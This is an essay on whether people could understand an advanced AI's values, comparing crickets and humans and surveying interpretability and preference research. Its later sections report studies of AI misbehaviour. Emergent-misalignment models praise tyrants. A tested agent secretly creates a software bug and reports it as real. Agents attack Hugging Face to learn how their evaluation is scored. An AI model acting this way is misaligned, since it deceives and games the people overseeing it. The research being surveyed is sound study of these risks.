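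The crickets groomed the heated antenna at about twice the rate seen in the other conditions and spent roughly four times as long on it, according to figures from White and Lynch in Newser's *Crickets show pain response*. Neither a stressful environment nor the cricket's sex made a difference. In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, White and Lynch say they think it unlikely that the heat had simply disturbed the crickets, because the grooming was aimed at the heated side and tapered off over several minutes, as rubbing does when a person burns a hand. They also point out that nobody can directly observe subjective experience in any animal, including humans. According to ScienceAlert, crickets now meet five of eight criteria that researchers use to judge whether an animal is likely to feel pain.

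Other insects behave similarly. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) reports that bumblebees touched on one antenna with a probe at the same temperature groomed that antenna more than the other for the first two minutes. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for longer-lasting effects in black garden ants. They cut off the end of one leg, burned it or only handled the ant, then gradually heated the surface it was walking on. Four days later, ants that had lost part of a leg sped up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants sped up only at 38 °C. Burned ants didn't speed up until 40 °C, but the share of time they spent moving changed at a lower temperature than it did in uninjured ants.

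Vorjans and her co-authors say that tests like these can strengthen the case that an animal feels pain but never prove it. A 2023 review, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, found evidence in insects and crustaceans consistent with each of its six behavioural criteria, but no evidence that they prefer painkillers when injured. If a hurt cricket sought out a drug that did nothing except relieve pain, its behaviour would be harder to explain as a reflex.

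### What a cricket can be said to value

If heat feels bad to a cricket, the cricket wants to avoid it for its own sake, and people can easily understand why. If heat doesn't feel like anything to the cricket, it values an undamaged antenna only in the loose sense that a refrigerator values keeping its contents cold. The grooming study makes it more plausible that heat feels bad to crickets but doesn't establish it.

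It is less clear what a female wants when she follows a song. She will also walk towards a loudspeaker playing one, which is a mistake if she wants a mate but not if she wants to be near the rhythm. The five neurons respond to the rhythm, so they respond to a good recording as they would to a male. But females evolved to respond to that rhythm because males produce it. Researchers who know what every neuron in the circuit does still can't tell from the circuit alone which she wants, just as watching the tea-drinker can't show whether it likes tea or wants to empty the tin.

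A cricket mostly pursues food, safety and mates. A person can state these aims, understand why a cricket would pursue them, and predict much of the behaviour they lead to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People, like crickets, want food, safety and mates. Most human values are additions to these, so a cricket that could read a full list of human values would recognise a few. If an AI's values were related to ours in the same way, it would have most of our values and some further ones that we couldn't understand. But people and crickets share these basic values because both evolved, and Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not have any of them. An AI with none of them would differ from us more than we differ from crickets.

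Even when two parties share a value, the weaker one may not benefit. Farms raise about 370 billion crickets a year for food, according to the headline of White and Lynch's article. A farmer who hates being burned may not care at all whether a cricket gets burned. Similarly, an AI that wanted to stay safe would share a value with us, but it would want its own safety and might do nothing for ours.

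The values that people have and crickets lack can also change how people act on the values they share with crickets. A hunger striker wants food as much as anyone but refuses it for a cause. Someone who understood only hunger would expect her to eat. An AI with a few values we couldn't understand might likewise act strangely even where its aims looked familiar.

People know what crickets seek and roughly how they find it, whereas crickets know almost nothing about what people seek. Defenders of the cricket argument expect that an AI would likewise understand us while we failed to understand it. But crickets have never tried to understand people, because they can't form the idea that a person has values they might investigate. People can suspect that they are missing something about an AI and look for it.

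People also learned about crickets from the outside. Hedwig and his colleagues explained why a female follows a chirp without feeling drawn to it themselves. In principle, people could study an AI the same way, with the advantage that they can copy a program and rerun it under identical conditions. But the song circuit also shows how slow this work can be. The University of Cambridge reports that finding the right neuron in a cricket's brain can take a couple of hours, and that scientists first proposed the delay mechanism more than 25 years before Hedwig's team identified it. That work explained five neurons. PsyPost's *Neural circuit in the cricket brain detects the rhythm* puts the whole brain at up to a million neurons, and an AI's values might involve billions of connections.

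Crickets have no language, writing or instruments. A cricket that learned something unusual about people couldn't pass it on, and a colony of crickets understands promises no better than a single cricket does. A human who fails to understand something can write down where she got stuck, and somebody else may take the next step a century later. People also use telescopes to see what their eyes can't, and computers to do calculations that would take them too long. A fair comparison with an AI would therefore involve all of humanity, including its libraries and machines, rather than one person thinking alone.

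Finally, AI developers choose what a system trains on, much of it human writing, and what behaviour to reward, whereas crickets had no part in designing or teaching people. Developers often don't get what they intended, but they start with far more information about the system than a cricket has about a person.

These differences count against treating the cricket's situation as a forecast of ours, but they don't show that people could understand every value an AI might have. A community that keeps records and builds instruments may understand much more than an individual could and still reach a limit.

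### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch, whom Chomsky was answering, thinks there is no such limit. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. In his view, a cricket differs from a person in kind because it can't create explanations, but no being could be beyond people in the same way.

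Part of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. So can a person with a pencil and enough paper, because she can follow any program one step at a time. If an AI's thinking is a computation, as Deutsch believes all thinking is, its only advantages over her are speed and memory, and she can get more of both by using computers. Deutsch rejects the idea that the AI could have a kind of understanding that no extra speed or memory would give her. He thinks this amounts to saying that part of the world can't be explained, which he regards as no better than believing in the supernatural.

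But a person may not live long enough to grasp everything she could compute in principle. Suppose an AI decides how much it values an outcome by doing a trillion multiplications. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, she would need almost 32,000 years to repeat the calculation. A computer could do it for her in moments, but then she would have only the answer, which the AI could have given her.

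Even if she lived long enough to finish, she might not understand what she had done. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching symbols to symbols. People outside the room think from his replies that he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of the conversation. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand, but it also applies to a person who runs an AI's program by hand.

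Universality is also very common among machines. An old laptop with enough extra memory could carry out any computation, yet it doesn't understand general relativity. So something other than universality must enable people to understand things. Deutsch agrees, and thinks it is our ability to invent explanations and criticise them. He also admits that nobody knows how to program this ability, which makes it hard to be sure it has no limits.

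He has a better reply to the objection about time, which is that people rarely understand things by repeating them step by step. Newton's law of gravitation explains the motion of the planets in one line, and people can understand that motion without calculating every planet's position at every moment. If the AI's trillion multiplications followed some pattern, a person might learn the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture something close to the claim that neural networks always have a pattern short enough to learn, but the theory of computation doesn't settle whether one always exists.

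The argument is weakest for concepts that depend on experience, such as McGinn's example of what a bat experiences. A scientist could simulate every neuron in the bat's brain and still lack that concept, and humans might similarly fail to understand an AI that valued experiences unlike ours. Deutsch might say that a complete explanation would eventually give the scientist the concept, or a way of changing her brain to acquire it. But if understanding an AI's value required changing our brains, it would be fair to say that humans as they are now cannot understand it.

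### One ladder or many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objects to ranking crickets, people and superintelligent machines from least to most intelligent. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that no single scale measures all of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human could do unaided. A pocket calculator is better than any mathematician at arithmetic but useless at nearly everything else. Kelly also expects trade-offs between abilities, so that no mind could be the best at everything.

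He is right that "as far above us as we are above crickets" doesn't describe a measurable distance. But we don't need a single scale to say that one mind is more capable than another. If a machine is better than a person at each of a hundred abilities, it is more capable overall, however much weight we give to each ability. Trade-offs between abilities need not prevent this, because the machine doesn't have to be the best possible at any of them. It could also consist of many specialised systems that pass work to one another. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on a single scale either.

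Kelly's view might even make incomprehensible values more likely. If there are many kinds of thinking, an AI could have a kind that people lack completely, even if it was no better than us at most other things. If intelligence were a single scale, a more intelligent mind would have more of what we already have, and we might hope to understand it by thinking harder.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

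Chess offers a small-scale test of the question, because machines have played it better than people for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many close matches between its internal representations and concepts that human players use.

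Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They represented each concept as a vector v, a list of numbers that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line it had considered. They then looked for a v such that

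v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity in the inferior one, and the product measures how strongly the concept is present. Many vectors could meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out irrelevant detail.

Many of these vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To find useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, which did not fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. Together, the two stages would leave about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

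They then tested four of the strongest players in the world. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's calculated lines for those puzzles, without naming or describing the concepts. Finally, the players attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

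| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 percent) after it. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead, although the detour had looked like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculation, and found two out of four of AlphaZero's moves for that concept after the lesson, up from none before it.

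Another player had less success with the concept of giving up a pawn to gain space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right pawn advance in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and her co-authors suggest that people prioritize other things, such as getting the king to safety early.

The sample was very small, and the researchers present the result only as a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general, although top players do that anyway. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the specific concepts. The researchers also searched only for concepts that their method could represent as a single direction and teach to another network. The result is evidence that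 people can learn some concepts machines discover, but not that they could learn all of them.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters came to understand. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but nobody defined the concepts for them, and the researchers say the concepts are difficult to describe without oversimplifying. One of the researchers' descriptions, roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", would not help many players find the right move. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise something they couldn't state, as people recognise faces they couldn't describe.

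Everyone already knew AlphaZero's final goal, which is the most important fact about the study for the question of values. The goal was to win, or at least draw, and the grandmasters shared it. AlphaZero's intermediate aims, such as preferring space to extra pieces, were unfamiliar, but a player could see their point by following the line of play to a better position. If a final goal were unfamiliar, no further result would show why it was worth having.

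Some of AlphaZero's apparent values also have simple explanations. It often chooses a slow win when a quicker one is available, which might look like patience or even cruelty. Schut and colleagues point out that its training gave it no reason to finish quickly, whereas people get tired and run short of time. AlphaZero also assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. An observer who knew how AlphaZero was trained could understand both habits without learning any new concept.

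### Proofs that people can check without understanding

In mathematics, people can confirm that a machine is right before they understand why. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that they came from an evaluation that included about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, says that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

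The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Experts have not independently confirmed many of the rest. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) notes that checking these results may take people much longer than the model took to produce them.

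When Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can be very confident that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, even if she hasn't read the proof. But she may not know why the theorem is true, which method made the proof work, or whether that method would help with another problem. Lean also doesn't check whether the result is new or important, and she still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it does. If the definition of "prime number" accidentally included 9, Lean could accept a valid proof of a statement that isn't about the primes.

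So people can rely on some results that they don't understand, which crickets can't do. Understanding the results takes separate work, and OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences devoted to it. The manuscripts don't show that any of the results is impossible for people to understand. People posed the problems in their own terms, and every step that Lean accepts rests on definitions that a person can look up. A proof might be too long for anyone to take in as a whole, but that would not show that the model had a concept humans could never acquire.

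Checking an AI's conduct could be useful even without understanding the AI. For example, if engineers could prove that a system would never copy itself to another computer, nobody would need to know why it might try to. They would first have to define "copy itself" precisely enough for a computer to check, which is much easier than defining "deceive" or "harm". The proof would be about what the system does, and could leave its values entirely unknown.

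The manuscripts show little about what the model values, because people chose the problems. A better test would be to let such a model choose which theorems to prove, then see whether mathematicians could understand its choices. If it kept choosing questions that seemed pointless to them, they would have to find out whether it had noticed something they had missed, had picked up an odd habit in training, or cared about something in mathematics for which they had no concept.

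## What current AI systems show about machine concepts and values

Researchers can't examine a superintelligence, but they can study the internals and behavior of existing AI models. Their findings are relevant to the third premise of the cricket argument, which requires an AI to have concepts that people can't acquire and final goals that depend on those concepts.

### Whether different models form the same concepts

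Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If a network's concepts were instead accidents of its training, two networks with different training would probably represent the world differently, and we would have little reason to expect either to resemble us. The paper's title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a model that learned enough from either photographs or captions might recover the same reality.

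A model turns each input into a vector, but the numbers in one model's vectors don't correspond to those in another's. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For each photograph, they find the k other photographs whose vectors are nearest to it in model A, do the same in model B, and count how many appear in both sets. Averaged over n photographs, the score is

S = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

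where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of photograph i. If the models agree on three of every ten neighbours, the score is 0.3.

Huh and his co-authors compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models had learned only from text, but the better they were at predicting it, the more closely the captions they represented as similar corresponded to the images the vision models represented as similar.

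"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks pushes models towards the same solution. Brains face some of the same tasks, and the paper cites research finding similarities between neural networks and brains. If this explanation is right, capable AIs would tend to share many of our concepts. But the paper also notes that different senses give different information. Touch conveys a thing's shape but not its colour, so a model that learned only from touch might never form the same representations as one that learned from photographs. McGinn's example of the bat raises the same difficulty.

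### What remains after correcting for chance

Some of the apparent convergence between models came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. First, wider models represent each input with more numbers, and when the test uses few inputs, common measures of overall similarity give inflated scores by chance. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score well.

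To correct for both effects, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the data so that each image was paired with a random caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times gave a threshold τ that unrelated pairs would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

S_corrected = (S − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if S is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.36, for example, becomes about 0.06.

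They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

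*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison mixed up two differences, because the neighbour measure ignored distances and looked only at small groups of inputs, while the other measures used distances and looked at all the inputs. The paper introduces a measure that looks at all the inputs but ignores distances. For each model, it connects the inputs with the set of links that has the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts how many links two models share. Agreement on these links also generally rose with the models' size, even after the correction for chance.

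They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the models agreed about its length:

w = e^(−|ln(d_A / d_B)| / t)

d_A and d_B are the lengths in the two models, adjusted for scale, and t sets how much disagreement the test allows. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half when t is 1 and almost nothing when t is 0.01. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of larger models shrank. So models seem to converge on which things are related, both among neighbours and across the whole set, but much less on how closely they are related.

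*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) goes further than Gröger et al. and calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging on. Agreement about which items are neighbours doesn't settle what a representation is about, since one person may group whales with dolphins because both swim, and another because both nurse their young. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of similarity can't distinguish between such explanations, and that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Lucie's credit score raised the same problem, since it could represent her risk or an assessor's opinion of her.

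The tests also favour human concepts, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to put on Wikipedia. Gröger and his co-authors tested language models from 2022 and 2023, so their results may not hold for current ones. Even if models agreed completely, people might not be able to understand them, because two networks could converge on a distinction for which humans have no concept, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

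### Words a model is ready to say

Some of what goes on inside a language model does correspond to human words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. At each layer, a language model has a vector h that the next layer updates. The researchers estimated how a small change to h would affect the words the model might say, at that point or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find a model's general disposition to say a word, as opposed to its use of the word in one context. In outline, the reading is

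word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J describes how changes at this layer affect the final layer, on average, and W converts the final layer's activity into a score for each word or word part in the model's vocabulary. The norm and softmax functions only rescale the numbers.

In one test, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, but "orange" ranked first in the reading. When they told it to think about 3² − 2 while copying, the reading showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

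These readings might have reflected activity that made no difference to the model's answers. To check, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the reading. They replaced the vector for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

The researchers call the space made up of small combinations of these word vectors the J-space. When they split the model's full representation of a concept in two, the part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. Yet swapping that part worked in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping everything else.

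The model uses the J-space for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest word vectors almost eliminated the model's ability to answer questions requiring two steps of silent reasoning, but it could still judge well whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between adjusting your posture without noticing and deliberately planning where to go shopping.

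These experiments are good evidence that Claude does some of its reasoning with concepts people share. They can't show that Claude has no other concepts, because the lens can only return words and parts of words in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and his co-authors say that some readings make no sense to them. These may be noise, concepts that take several words to name, or something real that they don't recognise.

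The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. The other 90 percent or more could include many unfamiliar concepts, but when the researchers used another method to break the activity into features, those outside the J-space mostly dealt with grammar and bookkeeping.

### An argument from counting

Pierucci and his co-authors suspect that interpretability researchers find familiar concepts partly because they look for them. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents truth or refusal collects examples of that concept, then searches the model for matching activity. Even methods that start without labels usually count as successful when people can label the results. Pierucci and his co-authors ask why, if a network could organise information in so many ways, everything we find looks like something we already know. They compare this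 to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens in such a large universe.

The paper gives a mathematical argument that there is room for concepts we haven't found.

1. A state is the model's internal activity at one moment, and a property can be any set of states.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, the possible properties can't all be put in a numbered list.
3. Every finite description, in words or mathematics or code, can be put in such a list.
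4. So some properties have no finite description.

The second step, which comes from a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor, shows that no numbered list can contain every property. For any such list, we can number an endless series of different states and define a new property that includes state 1 exactly when the first property on the list excludes it, state 2 exactly when the second property excludes it, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list, so it isn't on the list.

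A real network has a finite number of possible states, so each of its properties has a finite description, even if that is just a list of the states that have it. But most of these descriptions would be impractically long. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states and 2^1,024 possible properties, or about 10^308. A 30-character alphabet allows only about 10^148 strings of 100 characters, so nearly every property of even this tiny network would need a description longer than 100 characters.

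This shows that a model could have concepts without human counterparts, but not that any model does. Most of the properties are arbitrary sets of states that make no difference to what the network does. If the five neurons in a cricket's song circuit could each be on or off, the circuit would have more than four billion possible properties, but that wouldn't mean crickets have four billion concepts. Pierucci and his co-authors accept this, and count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and the model uses it.

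Another reason the infinite version of the argument can't settle the matter is that anything a real network computes has a finite description, namely its program and weights. So a concept the network uses can't be one of the properties with no finite description. It might still have no description short or clear enough for people to understand, which is the problem Yampolskiy raised.

### How to look for a concept nobody can name

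Pierucci and his co-authors call a representation with no adequate human counterpart a xeno-representation, and propose a way to search for one. Researchers would start with a recurring pattern inside the model, without deciding what it means. They would then change the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changed consistently. They would try to describe the pattern in human terms only after this test. The pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation if several methods gave different or unconvincing descriptions of it while the pattern and its effects stayed the same.

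The paper imagines a line between a model's representation of love, z_L, and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, z_G. Any point along it is a mixture of the two:

z = (1 − a) z_L + a z_G

When a is 0.5, the point is halfway between love and a theorem. People have no idea what lies there, but the point exists mathematically whether or not the model ever uses it. Researchers could gradually increase a and observe the model's output. The model might begin to describe relationships in terms of self-reference, or connect affection with contradiction in some regular way that no human concept captures.

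Changing a network's activity at random can also change its output, so researchers would need to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. They should also look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find one that seems meaningful by chance. The paper suggests comparing two explanations with a Bayes factor:

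BF = P(data | the pattern has a specific effect) / P(data | any disturbance would do this)

A value of 20 would mean the results were 20 times more probable if the pattern had a specific effect, but it wouldn't show that humans couldn't understand the pattern.

All the paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and some would be easy to understand once found. For example, one imagined pattern makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a", which is strange but easy to follow. It would be hard to tell a concept nobody can understand from one nobody has understood yet. Researchers could try to teach people the concept with examples, as Schut and her co-authors did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. If people learned to recognise new cases, they would have learned at least part of it, even if they couldn't put it into words. Failure would be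 less informative, because a better lesson might have worked.

### Choices that fit a scale

Values are harder to look for than concepts, and behaviour alone can't show what an agent wants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked instead whether language models' choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences at all. They gave models many pairs of outcomes, each described in words, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a score to each outcome so that a larger difference between two scores meant a more reliable preference:

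P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here m_A and m_B are the average values of outcomes A and B to the model, s_A and s_B measure how much each outcome's value varies around its average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If they differ by one standard deviation, which is the square root in the formula, it should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 percent of the time.

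Larger models fitted this description better. They were less likely, for example, to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted scores also revealed some preferences that are alarming but that anyone can understand. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, seemed to value lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

Results like these may depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys could measure the cultural values of language models. Small changes in the presentation of a question could change the results, and a model's position on some cultural questions didn't predict its position on others. This is a reason to distrust a number obtained from one kind of forced choice, though the study didn't directly test every preference that Mazeika and his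 co-authors reported.

Pierucci and his co-authors add that a utility function can summarise a model's choices without showing what inside the model produces them. It also can't reveal a value that depends on a concept humans lack, because people wrote all the options the model chose between.

Gurnee and his co-authors found signs of a preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its written answers usually did not show. They asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started an answer for it that picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, far more so than in a version of the model from before its training as an assistant. Yet in 88 percent of cases, Claude went on to argue for the option they had given it.

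### Values in ordinary conversations

The answers AI models give when people ask for help with real problems can also show what the models treat as important. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025. About 308,000 of them involved subjective judgement. The researchers used Claude to identify the values Claude had expressed in these conversations and found 3,307 different ones.

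The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It strongly supported the user's values in about 28 percent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 percent, often because the user wanted something harmful. In a few conversations Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, and the researchers thought users had probably manipulated it into doing so.

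None of these values is hard to understand, and Anthropic had trained Claude to have many of them. But a model with a different final goal might still express values such as helpfulness and professionalism because its developers rewarded that. The method would also have missed a value without a name, since Claude could only label what it found with words. So the study shows that people can recognise the values Claude expresses, but it can't rule out that Claude has others.

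### Bad code and villains

Training can also make a model behave badly, and the kind of bad behaviour can be evidence of how the model represents values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the security flaws. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for tyrants.

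In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security lesson. The assistant's code was the same, but training on these examples didn't make the model broadly misaligned. So the misalignment came from what the original examples implied about the assistant, not from the insecure code alone. A model that secretly sabotages someone who asks for help is acting maliciously, and in the original experiment GPT-4o seems to have learned to be malicious in general.

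People who have read many stories about villains readily connect a flaw in a program with admiration for tyrants, but a mind with no human concept of malice would have no obvious reason to do so. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked inside models that had undergone similar training and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". It was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made a model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better.

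The misconduct was familiar, but nobody intended it and it was hard to predict from the training data. Betley and his co-authors deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and most answers were still acceptable, even to the selected questions. Another model given the same training might have learned something else. The experiment is evidence that some unwanted values will take a human form, but it doesn't show that all of them will.

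### The Assistant and what might lie behind it

These results fit well with the Persona Selection Model, in which training selects the Assistant from the many characters a language model can imitate. Training on examples of sabotage would then make the language model favour an Assistant who would commit sabotage. If an AI's values are only those of the selected character, people can study them much as they would study a person's.

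Betley's experiment doesn't refute the rival Shoggoth view, which places another agent behind the Assistant, because that agent could play a villain just as well. Marks and his co-authors treat the Shoggoth view as one end of a range of possibilities about where a language model's agency comes from. They use it to ask whether the Assistant accounts for all of that agency.

Gurnee and his co-authors looked for a point of view inside Claude before and after its training as an assistant. Before this training, the J-space contained concepts that the model used in reasoning but that didn't seem to reflect a particular point of view. After it, signs of the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still reading a user's message.

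When the researchers asked Claude to play a cynic or a demon, words such as "disclaimer" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space just before it answered, which didn't happen in the earlier version. The model seemed to be keeping track that it was not speaking as Claude. It marked the demon as fictional but not the Assistant, so it looks more as if the Assistant was playing the demon than as if some other actor was playing both, which is how a defender of the Shoggoth view might read the result.

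This is weak evidence against a hidden agent, because the J-space contains only what a model could put into words. An agent with inscrutable goals is what the method would be most likely to miss. The earlier version of Claude may have had its own point of view in a form the researchers didn't recognise, and they say it is difficult even to imagine what that would look like.

Another experiment tested whether concepts with ethical names could change what a model did. Gurnee and his co-authors took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to reply with thoughts based on Anthropic's written principles. They left this question out when they tested the model. In one test, Claude had to write a progress report as an agent that had looked for software bugs, found none and secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting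 the bug as real), the training lowered Claude's average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed 176 such words, the average rose to 0.22, erasing nearly all the improvement. In a second test, based on role-playing with a hidden instruction to deceive users, suppressing such words removed only part of the improvement. In the first test at least, people could name the concepts that were making the model more honest, but nobody has shown that people could do this for all of a model's values.

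An AI's aims can be recognisable to humans and still be unwelcome. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the main aim of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be to understand how their evaluation was scored.

### What could move later systems away from human concepts

Current language models first learn to predict human writing, which strongly favors learning human concepts. Reinforcement learning instead favors concepts that help the model get a reward. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained to solve problems with reinforcement learning and no worked examples of reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained a successor with a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning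 easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Agents that communicate with each other may drift further from human language and concepts. Pierucci et al. cite an experiment in which agents learned to communicate in human language, then trained together for a reward that depended only on completing a task. Their messages remained useful to them but became less like ordinary language, unless the researchers added rewards for staying close to it. In other experiments, agents that learned to communicate also came to represent the world more similarly to each other. A group of agents might therefore develop a code and concepts to go with it because these help them cooperate, whether or not humans could understand them.

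But an unfamiliar code can express familiar concepts. Doctors, for example, describe ordinary broken bones with abbreviations their patients can't read. A system that learns without human data can also arrive at human concepts, as AlphaZero did in chess, although chess is an easier case than acting in the world and pursuing many goals at once.

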